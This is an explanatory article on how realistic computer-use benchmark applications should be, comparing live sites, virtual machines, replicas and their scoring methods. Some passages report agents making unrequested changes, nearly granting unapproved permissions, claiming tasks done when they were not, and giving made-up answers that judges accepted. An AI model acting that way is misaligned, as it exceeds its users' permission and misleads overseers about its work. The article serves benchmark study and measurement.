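# Realism in Computer-Use Benchmarks: How Closely Test Applications Should Match Real Software

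## What a computer-use benchmark is and what realism means in it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen and clicking, typing or scrolling. A computer-use benchmark consists of tasks for such agents, the applications in which they attempt the tasks, and a method for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. The main result is usually the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task.

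A test application is any program or website, real or imitated, in which a tester runs an agent. Some are live commercial websites, some are ordinary desktop programs inside a virtual machine, and some are toy pages that a researcher wrote quickly. Benchmark designers disagree about how closely a test application has to match the software people use. They disagree partly because "realistic" covers several separate properties, and partly because testers lose most of the controls they need when they use a live service, which is the most realistic choice.

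### One test episode

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta built DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 phone applications. Their paper, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), explains it with the example task of sending 50 dollars to a contact called Alice in a payment app.

The designer has to write three things before any agent runs. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, a system that generates desktop tasks automatically, put them in a triple:

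τ = (x, e, c)

Here x is the task text that the agent receives, e is a procedure that puts the application into its starting state, and c is a set of success criteria that a program can check. For the payment task, x is "Send $50 to Alice". Running e might load a database in which the user has $180, Alice is a contact, and the transfer history has no $50 payment to her. The criteria c require that such a payment exists at the end.

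The starting state can be faulty. If the wallet holds only 30 dollars, no agent can succeed, and if the history already contains the payment, an agent that does nothing will pass. D'Oro and colleagues check automatically for both faults and exclude any combination of task and data that has either one.

The agent now gets the task text and a screenshot. It responds with a single action, such as a tap at a given point on the screen. The harness, the software connecting the agent and the application, carries out the tap, the application changes, and the agent gets a new screenshot. A competent agent taps "Send", picks Alice, types 50 and confirms. Each action changes the application's state, but the agent can't always see the change. Typing 50 fills a box on the screen, but confirming adds a row to a table of transfers and lowers a stored balance, and the screen may show only a green tick.

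The loop stops when the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of steps. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 17 imitated phone apps, allows 50 steps per task. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated phone that runs in a web browser, allows 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, plus 15 more if the agent has to fill in an answer form.

Finally, a benchmark needs a way to determine whether the agent succeeded. One option is a state check, a program that inspects the application's stored data. In DigiWorld, it queries the database, compares the final state with the initial one, and passes the attempt if the expected record has appeared. If the task asks a question, such as "What is the account balance?", the program looks up the true value and compares the agent's reply with it. Some benchmarks give partial credit. Wei and colleagues, for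 example, score an attempt as the fraction of checks passed. The alternative to a state check is a model judge, another AI model that looks at the screenshots or the agent's answer and decides whether the agent did the job.

### How far each kind of verdict can go wrong

A model judge bases its verdict on what the screen shows. If the agent paid the wrong Alice, or paid the right one twice, the last screenshot may still look correct, and Wei and colleagues warn that a judge can reward such an outcome without detecting the error in the underlying data. Wu and colleagues reviewed 118 attempts on a physical phone by hand and found that the judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, had misjudged 12 of them. GPT-5.4 also misjudged 12 of the same 118 attempts, though not exactly the same 12. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a model judge passed 15.4% of the failed attempts on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of real Android apps, and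 27.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop programs.

State checks are not automatically better. In the same comparison, check scripts that a generator wrote without first inspecting the application wrongly passed 16.9% and 25.9% of failed attempts, which is hardly an improvement. Such a script can look in the wrong place for the transfer.

Checkers can also be too strict. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. The agent had completed the task in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7%. OSWorld's state checks missed valid alternative solutions in 8 of 57 attempts, while the audit found no errors in 24 attempts from WorkArena, which checks records in the business platform ServiceNow. These samples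 are small, and the audit covered only failures, so it doesn't estimate how often benchmarks pass attempts that should fail.

A carefully designed judge can do much better than the figures above suggest. The judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) almost never passed an attempt that human annotators would fail, and its designers credit the way it scores screenshots rather than a stronger underlying model. But no judge can recover a fact that never appeared on screen, so for a task such as a money transfer, a tester will want to check the application's stored data.

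### Why testers want control of the application's state

Wu and colleagues give the fullest account of the problems with using everyday commercial apps in benchmarks. The apps' state is hard to read, write and duplicate, and many actions in them can't be undone. All four problems arise in the payment example.

A tester must first be able to read an app's data to judge whether an agent completed the task. Real apps keep data such as balances and orders partly in proprietary storage and partly on the company's servers, and the tools developers use to inspect a phone from outside do not reliably reach it. A tester who can read all the data can also check for unintended changes. Wu and colleagues compare the whole simulated phone before and after each attempt and flag any change the task did not call for, such as an unrequested message. The nine agents they tested left such changes in between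 4.7% and 14.5% of attempts, and the more capable agents did not consistently leave fewer.

Setting the state means specifying, for example, that the wallet holds 180 dollars and that a user named Alice exists. On a real service, someone has to open an account, put money in it and get another person to sign up as Alice.

The next agent must also start from the same state. After a successful transfer, the wallet holds 130 dollars and the history has a new entry, so without a reset the second agent takes a different test from the first. Live apps also change on their own. Feng and colleagues show that the same task can bring up different search suggestions on different devices, and that an item in a shopping cart can be available in one run and unavailable in another.

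Being able to copy an application's starting state matters most for training. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, some widely used methods compare several attempts that begin from an identical state, so a payment task needs many identical wallets at once. A sandbox is a closed environment that a tester can reset exactly and that has no effect outside itself. It can provide these wallets, and no real money moves when an agent pays the wrong person.

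Ordinary consumer services offer outside testers none of this. Business platforms can be more open. WorkArena's scripts read ServiceNow's records, for example, but the benchmark still depends on live instances that it cannot reset to a fixed state.

### A definition of realism, and its limits

D'Oro and colleagues turn these needs into five design principles, which they call PRISM:

- privileged verification: wherever possible, the verdict rests on the application's internal state;
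- realistic environments;
- integrity-checked configurations: every starting state is possible, coherent and not already solved;
- sandboxed execution;
- multifactorial variability: the tester can vary data, appearance and starting screen independently.

Under their realism principle, test applications should "faithfully reproduce the visual appearance, interaction patterns, and functional complexity of real-world applications". This covers three kinds of fidelity. Visual fidelity is how closely a test application looks like the real one. Interaction fidelity is how closely its responses to taps, typing and navigation match the real one's. Functional fidelity is how much of the real application's features, data and background behaviour it has.

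D'Oro and colleagues combine the three into one scale to grade existing benchmarks. Real applications and high-fidelity clones with the complexity of a commercial product get the top grade. Purpose-built applications that have realistic interaction and visual complexity but don't copy a real product get the middle grade. Toy or heavily simplified interfaces get the lowest grade.

Nine of the eleven benchmarks in their comparison receive the top grade, so the scale is of little use for judging how closely test applications match real software. WebVoyager receives it for live testing, in which the agent works on a publicly used service that the tester does not control, and OSWorld for running unmodified desktop programs. REAL-bench receives it for replicas, which are purpose-built copies of named products such as Airbnb and Gmail, cut off from the real services. MobileWorld receives it for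 a mixture that includes stand-ins, which are existing open-source programs used in place of commercial ones, such as the workplace chat tool Mattermost. A real payment service handling real money would receive the same grade as a competent copy with a pretend database.

DigiWorld also has the top grade, which seems generous. DigiWorld describes its applications as purpose-built, and they have generic names such as Payment, Banking and Ryde, which sounds closer to the wording of the middle grade. The appendix justifies the grade of each of the ten other benchmarks but doesn't explain DigiWorld's.

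WebVoyager and DigiData-Bench, which run on live websites and live phone apps, satisfy only one of the five principles, realism.

### Splitting realism further

Software designers faced the same problem with prototypes. McCurdy, Connors and colleagues (2006), in *Breaking the fidelity barrier*, argued that "low-fidelity" and "high-fidelity" were too coarse, since a prototype can be polished in one respect and crude in another. They proposed five scales: visual refinement, breadth of functions, depth of functions, richness of interaction and richness of data.

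Feng and colleagues do something similar for their imitated apps, and are unusually clear about what they left out. They reproduce three properties on the pages they chose to build and simplify four others. The right-hand column below shows how each property applies to an imagined payment app.

| Property | Treatment in AppSim-Bench | What it would mean in the payment app |
|---|---|---|
| Visual appearance | Reproduced | The contact list and the Send button look like the real product's |
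| In-page interaction | Reproduced | The Confirm button stays grey until the amount box holds a number |
| Navigation | Reproduced | "Back" from the confirmation page leads to the amount page |
| Functional breadth | Simplified | Sending money works; splitting a bill or disputing a charge does not |
| Dynamic content | Simplified | No changing promotions, no payment request arriving halfway through |
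| System-level factors | Simplified | No slow connection, no page that fails to load |
| Data scale | Simplified | A dozen contacts and a month of transfers, where a real user has hundreds and years |

The first row is visual fidelity, the next two are interaction fidelity, and the remaining four are functional fidelity. Wu and colleagues add some items that matter particularly for payments. Their simulator, which includes a version of the Chinese payment app Alipay, does not model fraud checks, sudden delays or changes in company policy unless someone writes them in.

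Feng and colleagues argue that the four simplifications are largely unrelated to whether an agent can bring about a target change of state. For the bare payment task, that is fair for promotions but less convincing for the other omissions. If the contact list has three hundred names instead of three, it may include four Alices, and choosing between them becomes the hard part. If the connection stalls after the agent taps Confirm, the agent has to decide whether to tap again, and the wrong choice costs 50 dollars. Missing features can even help the agent, because AppSim-Bench shows a "page under development" notice wherever a page does not exist, so the agent gets an early sign of a wrong turn that the real app would not give.

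So the acceptable simplifications depend on what the tester wants to claim. Claiming that an agent can operate a payment screen requires the first three rows of the table, while claiming that it can be trusted with a wallet also requires most of the others.

### A lifelike application can carry an unlifelike task

Realism applies to the task as well as the application, and a benchmark can easily have one without the other. In a flawless copy of a payment app, a tester could ask the agent to count the transfers above 20 dollars to people whose names begin with A, but hardly anyone would want that. "Pay Alice back for my half of dinner" is an ordinary request even in a crude app, provided that the agent can find the bill in a chat message and work out half.

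The OSWorld benchmark uses real desktop programs, but most of its 361 tasks are realistic but simple, according to *OSWorld*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. These tasks need fewer than ten steps and take a person a few minutes. In one, the agent must duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. Several AI developers have since reported scores above the human level on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026).

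XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has more realistic tasks than before, but some of its applications are less realistic. The tasks are far closer to office work, and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, up from roughly two minutes. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read the right amount off messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, notice a new message that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The applications include 31 websites that the designers host themselves, among them imitations of email, banking and team chat. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed 20.6% of the new tasks. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 44.33% on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

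The two benchmarks differ in length, scoring and much else, so the drop does not measure the effect of task realism alone. But it does show that a benchmark can be hard for a strong agent even if not all of its applications are real.

Task realism also has two levels. Dong and colleagues ask that each task follow a workflow that practitioners in the field would recognise. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adds that if the score is meant to reflect performance in an occupation or a process, the tasks together have to represent it. Fifty realistic money transfers, for example, would be a poor sample of what people do with a phone. *RealClawBench* (2026) tests this second level by comparing existing benchmarks with 76,155 real sessions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The benchmarks often had too few requests that depend on the user's own files and on the current state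 of the machine. The sessions come from one population of users, mostly developers, so the comparison does not show that the benchmarks' tasks are unrealistic for everyone.

Designers take four positions on how realistic the applications should be. The first is to test on real software, because any imitation may leave out difficulties that agents will meet in use. The second is to build replicas of well-known products, which keep the familiar screens and workflows and let the tester control the data. The third, argued by Wu and colleagues, is to simulate only what the agent can see and do, since an agent that works from screenshots and taps has no contact with the company's servers. The fourth is to use many simple applications that don't closely match any one product, and to vary their look, content and starting screen so that an agent cannot score well by memorising one of them.

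## The case for testing agents on real software

The main attraction of real software is that the tester doesn't have to trust an imitation. If an agent finds a flight on Google Flights, for example, the tester doesn't have to ask whether a replica matches the real site. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) chose live websites for *WebVoyager* because these sites reflect how people would use an agent. They list floating advertisements, pop-up windows and constant updates among the difficulties of live sites, and argue that a successful agent should be able to cope with them. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) add cookie notices and network delays to these difficulties, and argue that closed test environments overstate how robust agents are because they are too clean.

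Real software also comes in odd designs that a tester might never think to build. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve agents on physical phones with real Chinese apps. The best agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 61.0% of basic tasks in 12 very popular apps but only 41.8% in 68 less common ones, although tasks in both groups take between five and six steps on average. The two groups had different tasks, which may explain part of the drop, but unfamiliar layouts seem the more likely cause. Someone building 68 imitations would probably make them more alike than 68 real apps are.

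Testers can evaluate agents on real software through live testing or by installing an unmodified program in a virtual machine or phone emulator. Live testing covers almost any application but gives testers little control over it. Installing the program gives them much more control but works for a narrower range of programs.

### Live testing on websites and phone apps

WebVoyager is the most widely used live benchmark for websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web as a more demanding alternative. Live benchmarks for phones include MobileBench-OL and DigiData-Bench, a set of Android tasks introduced in *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

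| Benchmark | Size | Who or what judges an attempt | What the designers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 643 tasks on 15 websites | People, or GPT-4V looking at screenshots and the agent's answer | Sites that need a login or a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps out automated visitors); a fixed correct answer for 77.7% of tasks |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 websites | At least two people per attempt, or a model judge called WebJudge | Sites with strong protection against bots; a permanent task list |
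| DigiData-Bench | 309 tasks in 37 apps | The person who set up and watched the attempt | Unattended runs, except on about half the tasks |
| MobileBench-OL | 1,080 tasks in 80 apps | Rules that look for certain text and buttons in the record of the attempt | A true reset after actions that nobody can undo; tasks that span several apps |

These benchmarks tend to leave out tasks with consequences. In every WebVoyager task, the agent looks up information, such as the nearest Apple shop that has a particular iPad cover in stock, which it can do without an account and without changing anything on the site.

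Sun and colleagues can be more ambitious because a person prepares the app before each attempt and then watches the agent. That person stopped the agent in 0.5% of attempts, or one or two in a full run of 309 tasks, mostly because it was about to grant a permission the user had not approved. The automatic version of the benchmark drops any task that needs manual preparation, a login or location data, or that risks a dangerous side effect. These rules would exclude a payment to Alice, and they leave about half the tasks.

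MobileBench-OL includes apps that need an account, so changes made during testing have to be undone. After each round, an agent carries out 255 reset tasks, such as emptying a shopping cart or switching off an app's large-text mode for older users. Human checks found that 92% to 97% of the resets had worked, depending on the group of tasks, which leaves roughly 14 undone. Wu, Yang and colleagues loosen the success rule for actions that can't be reversed. For example, a daily sign-in counts as a success if the agent taps the button or if the page already shows that the user has signed in that day, so an agent tested later in the day may get an easier task.

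### How fast live tasks expire

*Mind2Web* (2023) saved web pages to stop them from changing, covering 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. But an agent working on saved pages can only follow the route that a person once took, and the scoring counts any other route as wrong, even if it would have worked. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that testing on saved pages can change which agent looks best. On saved pages for 40 tasks, MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web, chose the right action in 44.3% of steps, against 28.4% for GPT-4. The order reversed on the live sites, where GPT-4 reached 41.1% of the checkpoints that a successful attempt has to pass and MindAct reached 25.5%, although the two tests used different measures.

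Live tasks avoid this problem but stop working as sites change. Two papers have measured how many of Mind2Web's tasks still work on the live web:

- **After about one year:** Pan and colleagues selected 780 tasks, having already excluded those that mentioned particular dates or times. They found that 96 of them, or 12%, had expired.
- **After about two years:** Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks at random. They found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated reference routes.

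The two figures count different things, so they don't show that the rate of decay speeds up. A reference route can go out of date because a site has moved a menu, even though the task can still be done. Pan and colleagues also left out the tasks most likely to expire. Yuan and colleagues cite the second figure as nearly half of the tasks becoming outdated within two years, which slightly overstates what Xue and colleagues measured.

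The maintenance work gives another estimate. Pan and colleagues had to repair 18 of the 542 tasks they kept for their live benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, in three months. Each repair took about half as much human work as the original annotation. At that rate, they would repair about 13% of the tasks in a year, close to the 12% that had originally expired.

An expired task looks like a failure by the agent unless someone notices that it has expired. Researchers may skip or replace such tasks, but either approach makes scores harder to compare. *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) skips a task if its website is inaccessible at the time of testing, so agents tested in different weeks may face different tasks. Xue and colleagues promise to replace any expired task in Online-Mind2Web with one of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but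 scores from 2025 and 2026 can come from partly different sets of tasks.

A site can also differ between two visits on the same day, as in Feng and colleagues' examples of changing search suggestions and shopping carts. Pan and colleagues found that the agent's location, operating system and browser affect results, and they recommend Chrome or Firefox on Windows, preferably from a server in the United States.

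Still, careful live testing can be repeatable in the short run. Sun and colleagues tested one of their agents three times on the human-run version of DigiData-Bench, and the success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. They had written setup instructions for every task and had people follow them. This process is expensive, and a later redesign of an app could still affect the benchmark.

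### Judging an attempt from outside the service

Without access to a service's records, testers cannot use state checks and have to rely on people, model judges or rules about what appeared on the screen. People are accurate but slow. WebVoyager (He et al.) reported that GPT-4V agreed with human judges 85.3% of the time on its benchmark. When Xue and colleagues applied the same method to attempts on Online-Mind2Web, using the newer GPT-4o, agreement averaged 73.9%. One reason for the disagreement is that the WebVoyager judge reads the agent's final answer, which sometimes contains made-up claims that the judge accepts as true.

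WebJudge lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then judges whether the agent met them. It does not use the agent's final answer. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, its verdicts matched human judgments 85.7% of the time.

Even a fairly accurate judge can shift a benchmark's results. Sun and colleagues tried judges that were right 82% to 89% of the time. With GPT-4o as judge, the success rate of the best agent they tested rose from 47.3% to 53.6%. GPT-4o's own success rate as an agent rose the most, from 27.8% to 38.0%.

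Pan and colleagues tried fixed checkpoints instead, mostly web addresses that an agent must reach whatever route it takes. But only 46 of 104 test tasks had a last checkpoint that was enough to prove the agent had finished the job. The agent therefore has to pass every checkpoint, and any of them can break when the site changes.

The rules in MobileBench-OL have the best record of the automatic methods. They matched human verdicts in 97.5% of 1,080 attempts, and in 22 of the 27 errors they rejected a successful attempt. However, all of these attempts came from UI-TARS-1.5, and the designers had also used attempts by the same agent when writing the rules. An agent that works differently might complete tasks in valid ways that the rules miss. Wu, Hao and colleagues, who built the MobileGym simulator, also warn that an unexpected pop-up or a small app update can break such rules.

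### Why an agent scored 90% on one live benchmark and 30% on another

Browser Use, an open-source web agent, had a reported success rate of about 90% on WebVoyager. In 2025, Xue and colleagues tested it on Online-Mind2Web and found a success rate of 30.0%. Both benchmarks use live websites, so the gap can't be due to a difference in how realistic the software is.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap between agents' scores on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager combines some rewritten Mind2Web tasks with others generated by GPT-4 Turbo, and Xue and colleagues found that many of its tasks needed little work on the website itself. To show this, they built a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, including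 almost half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

The rules also differed from WebVoyager's. Xue and colleagues started every agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google Search, because they wanted to measure navigation. An agent that had done well on WebVoyager by searching Google would lose that shortcut.

The judging also differed, with WebVoyager's automatic judge producing Browser Use's 90% and people deciding the 30%. Xue and colleagues report that the WebVoyager judging method matched human judgments on 71.3% of Browser Use's attempts at Online-Mind2Web. If every disagreement had been a false pass, the method would have given Browser Use 58.7%. That still leaves about 30 points for the tasks, the ban on searching and other differences in the setup. This estimate is rough because a judge may make more mistakes on some tasks than on others.

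WebVoyager scores also masked a large difference between agents. Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator both had reported scores close to 90%, but on Online-Mind2Web, Operator completed 61.3% of tasks, twice as many as Browser Use.

By June 2026, the highest WebVoyager score listed by gentic.news was 97.1%, for H Company's agent Surfer 2, which leaves the benchmark little room to separate good agents. For Online-Mind2Web, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives a best result of 42.3%, from GPT-5 running in a simple agent program called SeeAct. The models on that leaderboard are more than a year old, and current ones very probably do better. Operator had already reached 61.3% under human judging in 2025. Running the 300 live tasks cost $171 with GPT-5 and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4, which ran in Browser Use and scored 40.0%.

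### Unmodified programs in a controlled machine

The second way of using real software avoids many of these problems. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who created OSWorld, put ordinary desktop programs in a virtual machine so that testers could write tasks for any of them without first building a simulation. According to *Agent S* (2024), which describes an agent tested on OSWorld, the programs include the LibreOffice office suite, the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program and the image editor GIMP. Each of the benchmark's 369 tasks has a description of its starting state and its own checking script, and the tester can reset the machine after every attempt.

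AndroidWorld does much the same for phones. Wu, Hao and colleagues describe it as having 116 task templates, whose details can vary between attempts, in 20 apps on an Android emulator. A program checks the outcome through Android's developer tools. By their measurements, each copy of the emulator takes about 4.5 GB of memory and 78 seconds to start, which is manageable for testing but heavy for training.

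Testers mainly give up choice of software. AndroidWorld's apps are system utilities and open-source programs, with none of the shopping, payment or social apps that people use every day. Some of those apps limit or block use in an emulator. Even when one runs there, testers cannot access the data on the company's servers.

How easily a real application can be reset for testing depends more on where it keeps its data than on whether it is open-source or commercial. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) applies OSWorld's method to Microsoft Windows, on the grounds that OSWorld consists mostly of Linux tasks while Windows has 73% of the market. The method works there because a Windows program that keeps its files on the machine is as easy to reset as a Linux one.

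OSWorld's virtual machine can restore Chrome exactly but not the websites it opens, and some tasks depend on those sites. Eight tasks use Google Drive. According to the benchmark's website, testers may have to set these up by hand or leave them out, which is why many results cover 361 tasks. Other tasks send the agent to public web pages. Changes to websites caused some of the more than 300 problems that XLANG Lab had fixed by the time it released the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

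### WorkArena, between the two

WorkArena, the benchmark built on ServiceNow, has 33 tasks by Yuan and colleagues' count. It uses real software on remote servers, but the tester has an instance set aside for testing. Researchers disagree about how to classify it. Yuan and colleagues group it with controlled environments such as WebArena, as does *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026). D'Oro and colleagues classify it as not sandboxed because its instances are live.

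Access to ServiceNow's records helps WorkArena judge attempts accurately. In results that Xue and colleagues reproduce from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent attempts judged by people, every attempt that WorkArena's checks had passed was a real success. The share was 79.0% for WebArena and 25.0% for AssistantBench, which runs on the open web and compares the agent's answer with a stored text.

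This arrangement lets a tester use real commercial software and still get reliable verdicts, a combination that neither live testing nor a virtual machine usually provides. But it works only when a vendor gives outsiders an instance and lets them read its data. It also limits the benchmark to one company's product, so a high score may reflect familiarity with ServiceNow.

### What a high OSWorld score shows

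When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of its tasks, and people completed 72.36%. On August 7, 2026, Intelligence-Indeed Agent led Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in the category for models that act only through the screen, not by writing code. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached 91.6%, but that figure covers 50 selected tasks and includes partial credit.

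These scores are well above the human score, but people were tested on the original tasks, before the 300 fixes. Vague instructions and faulty checks may have lowered their scores too, so the human score on the revised tasks could be higher.

Epoch AI found that many of the tasks are short and simple and do not need a graphical interface. An agent on a real computer can often open a terminal and write a few lines of code instead of clicking through menus. That is a good way to get the work done, but it tells the tester little about whether the agent can operate the program. Google provided a similar shortcut in WebVoyager. A tester who wants to measure one particular skill on real software has to find such shortcuts and block them.

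Epoch AI also found that success often depends on how the agent interprets an ambiguous instruction, and that the designers keep changing the benchmark, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. Epoch AI thinks a near-perfect score would mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in Linux-based environments. D'Oro and colleagues showed that because each task always starts from the same state, a script that blindly replays a model's recorded actions can do as well as the model.

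The choice of tasks can change which agent ranks highest, even when the software is real. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 1,058 people set their own tasks on real Windows and Ubuntu machines. Two anonymous agents attempted each task, and the person who set it judged the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was correct in 52.3% of its attempts and Operator in 37.4%, whereas Operator had led on Online-Mind2Web, with 61.3% to Claude's 56.3%. Several of the top agents on OSWorld also changed places. The participants' requests were more varied than OSWorld's tasks, and the agents ranked differently on requests that resembled those tasks than on requests that did not.

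### Whether the mess has to be real

Pop-ups and slow pages are a large part of the argument for testing agents on real software. MobileBench-OL uses real apps, but for one part of the benchmark Wu, Yang and colleagues added disturbances themselves. At each step, there was a 20% chance that the phone would repeat the agent's action, ignore it, show a loading page or display a pop-up. This gives every agent a similar amount of disruption, which would not happen if they met real advertisements by chance.

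Pop-ups reduced task completion the most. UI-TARS-1.5 completed about 60% of tasks with each of the other three disturbances but only 41.6% with pop-ups, because it often failed to find the button that closes them. The designers had prepared a small set of pop-up screens for each app. The method doesn't require a real app. Yuan and colleagues, for example, add pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and delays to websites that they generate from scratch.

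So testers can produce these disturbances without live software. The drop from 61.0% to 41.8% on less common apps would be harder to recreate, because designers can add only the difficulties they have thought of.

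## The case for building copies of well-known products

People do much of their online business through a small number of products. Someone who asks an agent to answer an email, book a room or order dinner often wants it done in Gmail, Airbnb or Uber Eats, and wants to know how well the agent works there. The companies don't let outsiders reset their servers, so some benchmark designers build copies they control.

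*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) copied 11 websites, chosen for their traffic and economic activity. The copies were meant to give other people tests they could repeat, and to let testers create problems that agents will eventually meet. A tester can't make the real Amazon run out of a product or the real Uber fail to find a driver, but can do both in a copy.

This argument works best if the tester only wants to make a claim about popular products. Agents did much worse on the less common apps in MobileBench-OL, so a score on copies of the best-known products probably overstates how well an agent handles other products.

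### Open-source programs filled with realistic data

The quicker way to copy a product is to take existing software of the same kind and fill it with realistic data. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for the web. Its online shop runs on the open-source software Magento and has about 90,000 products. Its forum contains posts from Reddit, and it also includes GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. The benchmark has 812 tasks. At release, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of them, and people completed 78.24%. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) extends the method by adding a classified ads site and has 910 tasks that depend on pictures as well as text.

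MobileWorld uses stand-ins on phones, such as Mattermost in place of Slack.

An existing program used as a stand-in for a well-known product is already complete, so the benchmark's designers don't have to write it. Its menus work, its search handles any query, and it has a real database that a checking script can read. GitLab is hardly an imitation, since many companies use the same software for their own code.

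Most open-source stand-ins don't look like the products people use. An agent may have learned during training where Amazon puts its filters, but that won't help it in a Magento shop. Some products also have no obvious open-source equivalent, so a tester who wants an airline's seat map or a ride-hailing app will probably have to build one.

Garg and colleagues criticise WebArena on three other grounds. Some of its tasks have artificially ambiguous goals or ask for things that people don't do on the web, agents can exploit shortcuts that real sites don't offer, and testers have to host the sites themselves. Rewriting the tasks would fix the first problem, but the other two are harder to fix because they come from the way the sites work.

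Access to the database hasn't made WebArena's verdicts fully reliable either, as AgentRewardBench showed.

### REAL: 11 websites written from scratch

Garg and colleagues wrote replicas instead, with names that hint at the originals. D'Oro and colleagues call this benchmark REAL-bench.

| Replica | Original | What an agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Staynb | Airbnb | Find, book and review holiday rentals |
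| Omnizon | Amazon | Search for products, fill a cart and pay |
| DashDish | DoorDash | Order food from restaurants |
| GoCalendar | Google Calendar | Create and change appointments |
| GoMail | Gmail | Read, label, delete and send emails |
| OpenDining | OpenTable | Reserve a table |
| NetworkIn | LinkedIn | Search for people and manage a profile |
| UDriver | Uber | Compare fares and request a ride |
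| FlyUnified | United Airlines | Search for flights, choose seats and book |
| TopWork | Upwork | Post jobs, apply for them and manage contracts |
| Zilloft | Zillow | Search for homes and contact the managers |

The replicas' prices, stock levels, messages, date and time zone are all fixed. The user is already logged in, and there are no CAPTCHAs or other defences against bots. Garg and colleagues describe the sites as accurate in functionality and interface, but they say in a disclaimer at the end of their paper that the sites "do not represent the full functionality or appearance of the actual websites". It is safer to rely on the disclaimer. The 11 sites also take their buttons, menus and other parts from one standard library, Material UI, so they may look more alike than the originals do.

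In one of the benchmark's 112 tasks, the user wants to book another stay, from 12 to 14 December, at the last place they stayed in London with a rating of at least 4.5 stars. The agent must look through past trips, check ratings, pick the right property, enter the dates, pay, and find the messaging page to send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier stay.

The replicas use local storage, a small store of data inside the browser, to record everything the agent changes. When the agent finishes, a program compares this data with its state before the task. Each task has a list of required changes. For the London trip, the list might include a new booking for the right property and dates, and a new message to the property's owner. The attempt passes only if every item on the list matches exactly. An extra, unwanted booking would cause the attempt to fail only if an item on the list rules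 it out.

For tasks that ask a question, a model judge compares the agent's answer with a rubric written for that task. Tasks that require both an action and an answer combine the two verdicts:

r = r_A × r_R

Here r_A is 1 if the stored data passes and 0 if it doesn't, and r_R is defined the same way for the answer. An agent that buys the right item but reports the wrong price therefore scores 0. Judging is easier than in live testing because the judge reads text and doesn't have to work out from screenshots whether a payment went through.

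Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist or paying with invalid card details. The agent passes if it reports the problem instead of claiming success. A tester could also ask for a non-existent flight on a live site, but shouldn't enter false card details at a real airline.

### REAL's scores in 2025 and since

When the benchmark launched in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did best, completing 46 of the 112 tasks (41.07%). Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 38.39%, OpenAI's o3 34.82% and GPT-4o 14.29%. All of them ran in the same simple agent program. The replicas of Upwork and United Airlines were consistently the hardest.

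Garg and colleagues found that agents commonly failed in two ways. They trusted their own record of their actions over what was on the screen. In the Amazon replica, for example, one agent failed to add the second of two items to the cart, then paid for the first and considered the job finished. Agents also got stuck in side menus. In the Uber replica, they would open the page for scheduling a later ride and fail to find the way back.

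OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, completed 7.14% of the tasks. Operator completed more than half of Online-Mind2Web's live tasks that same year, so the websites alone probably don't explain the difference. Garg and colleagues reviewed the attempts and found that the model was often distracted by irrelevant details and left out the last steps of several tasks. The setup may also have contributed, because a closed agent has to signal that it has finished by going to a special web address that includes its answer, which no ordinary website requires.

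The most recent scores are higher but hard to interpret. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page lists 44 agents and 233 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in first place at 74.73%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning appears twice, once with its launch score of 41.07% and once with 71.79%. No whole number of tasks out of 112 or 233 gives 71.79% or 74.73%, so these two scores probably come from other sets of tasks. The list doesn't show that agents improved from 41% to 75% on the same test. The top-ranked models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

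### How coding agents and people built 17 phone apps

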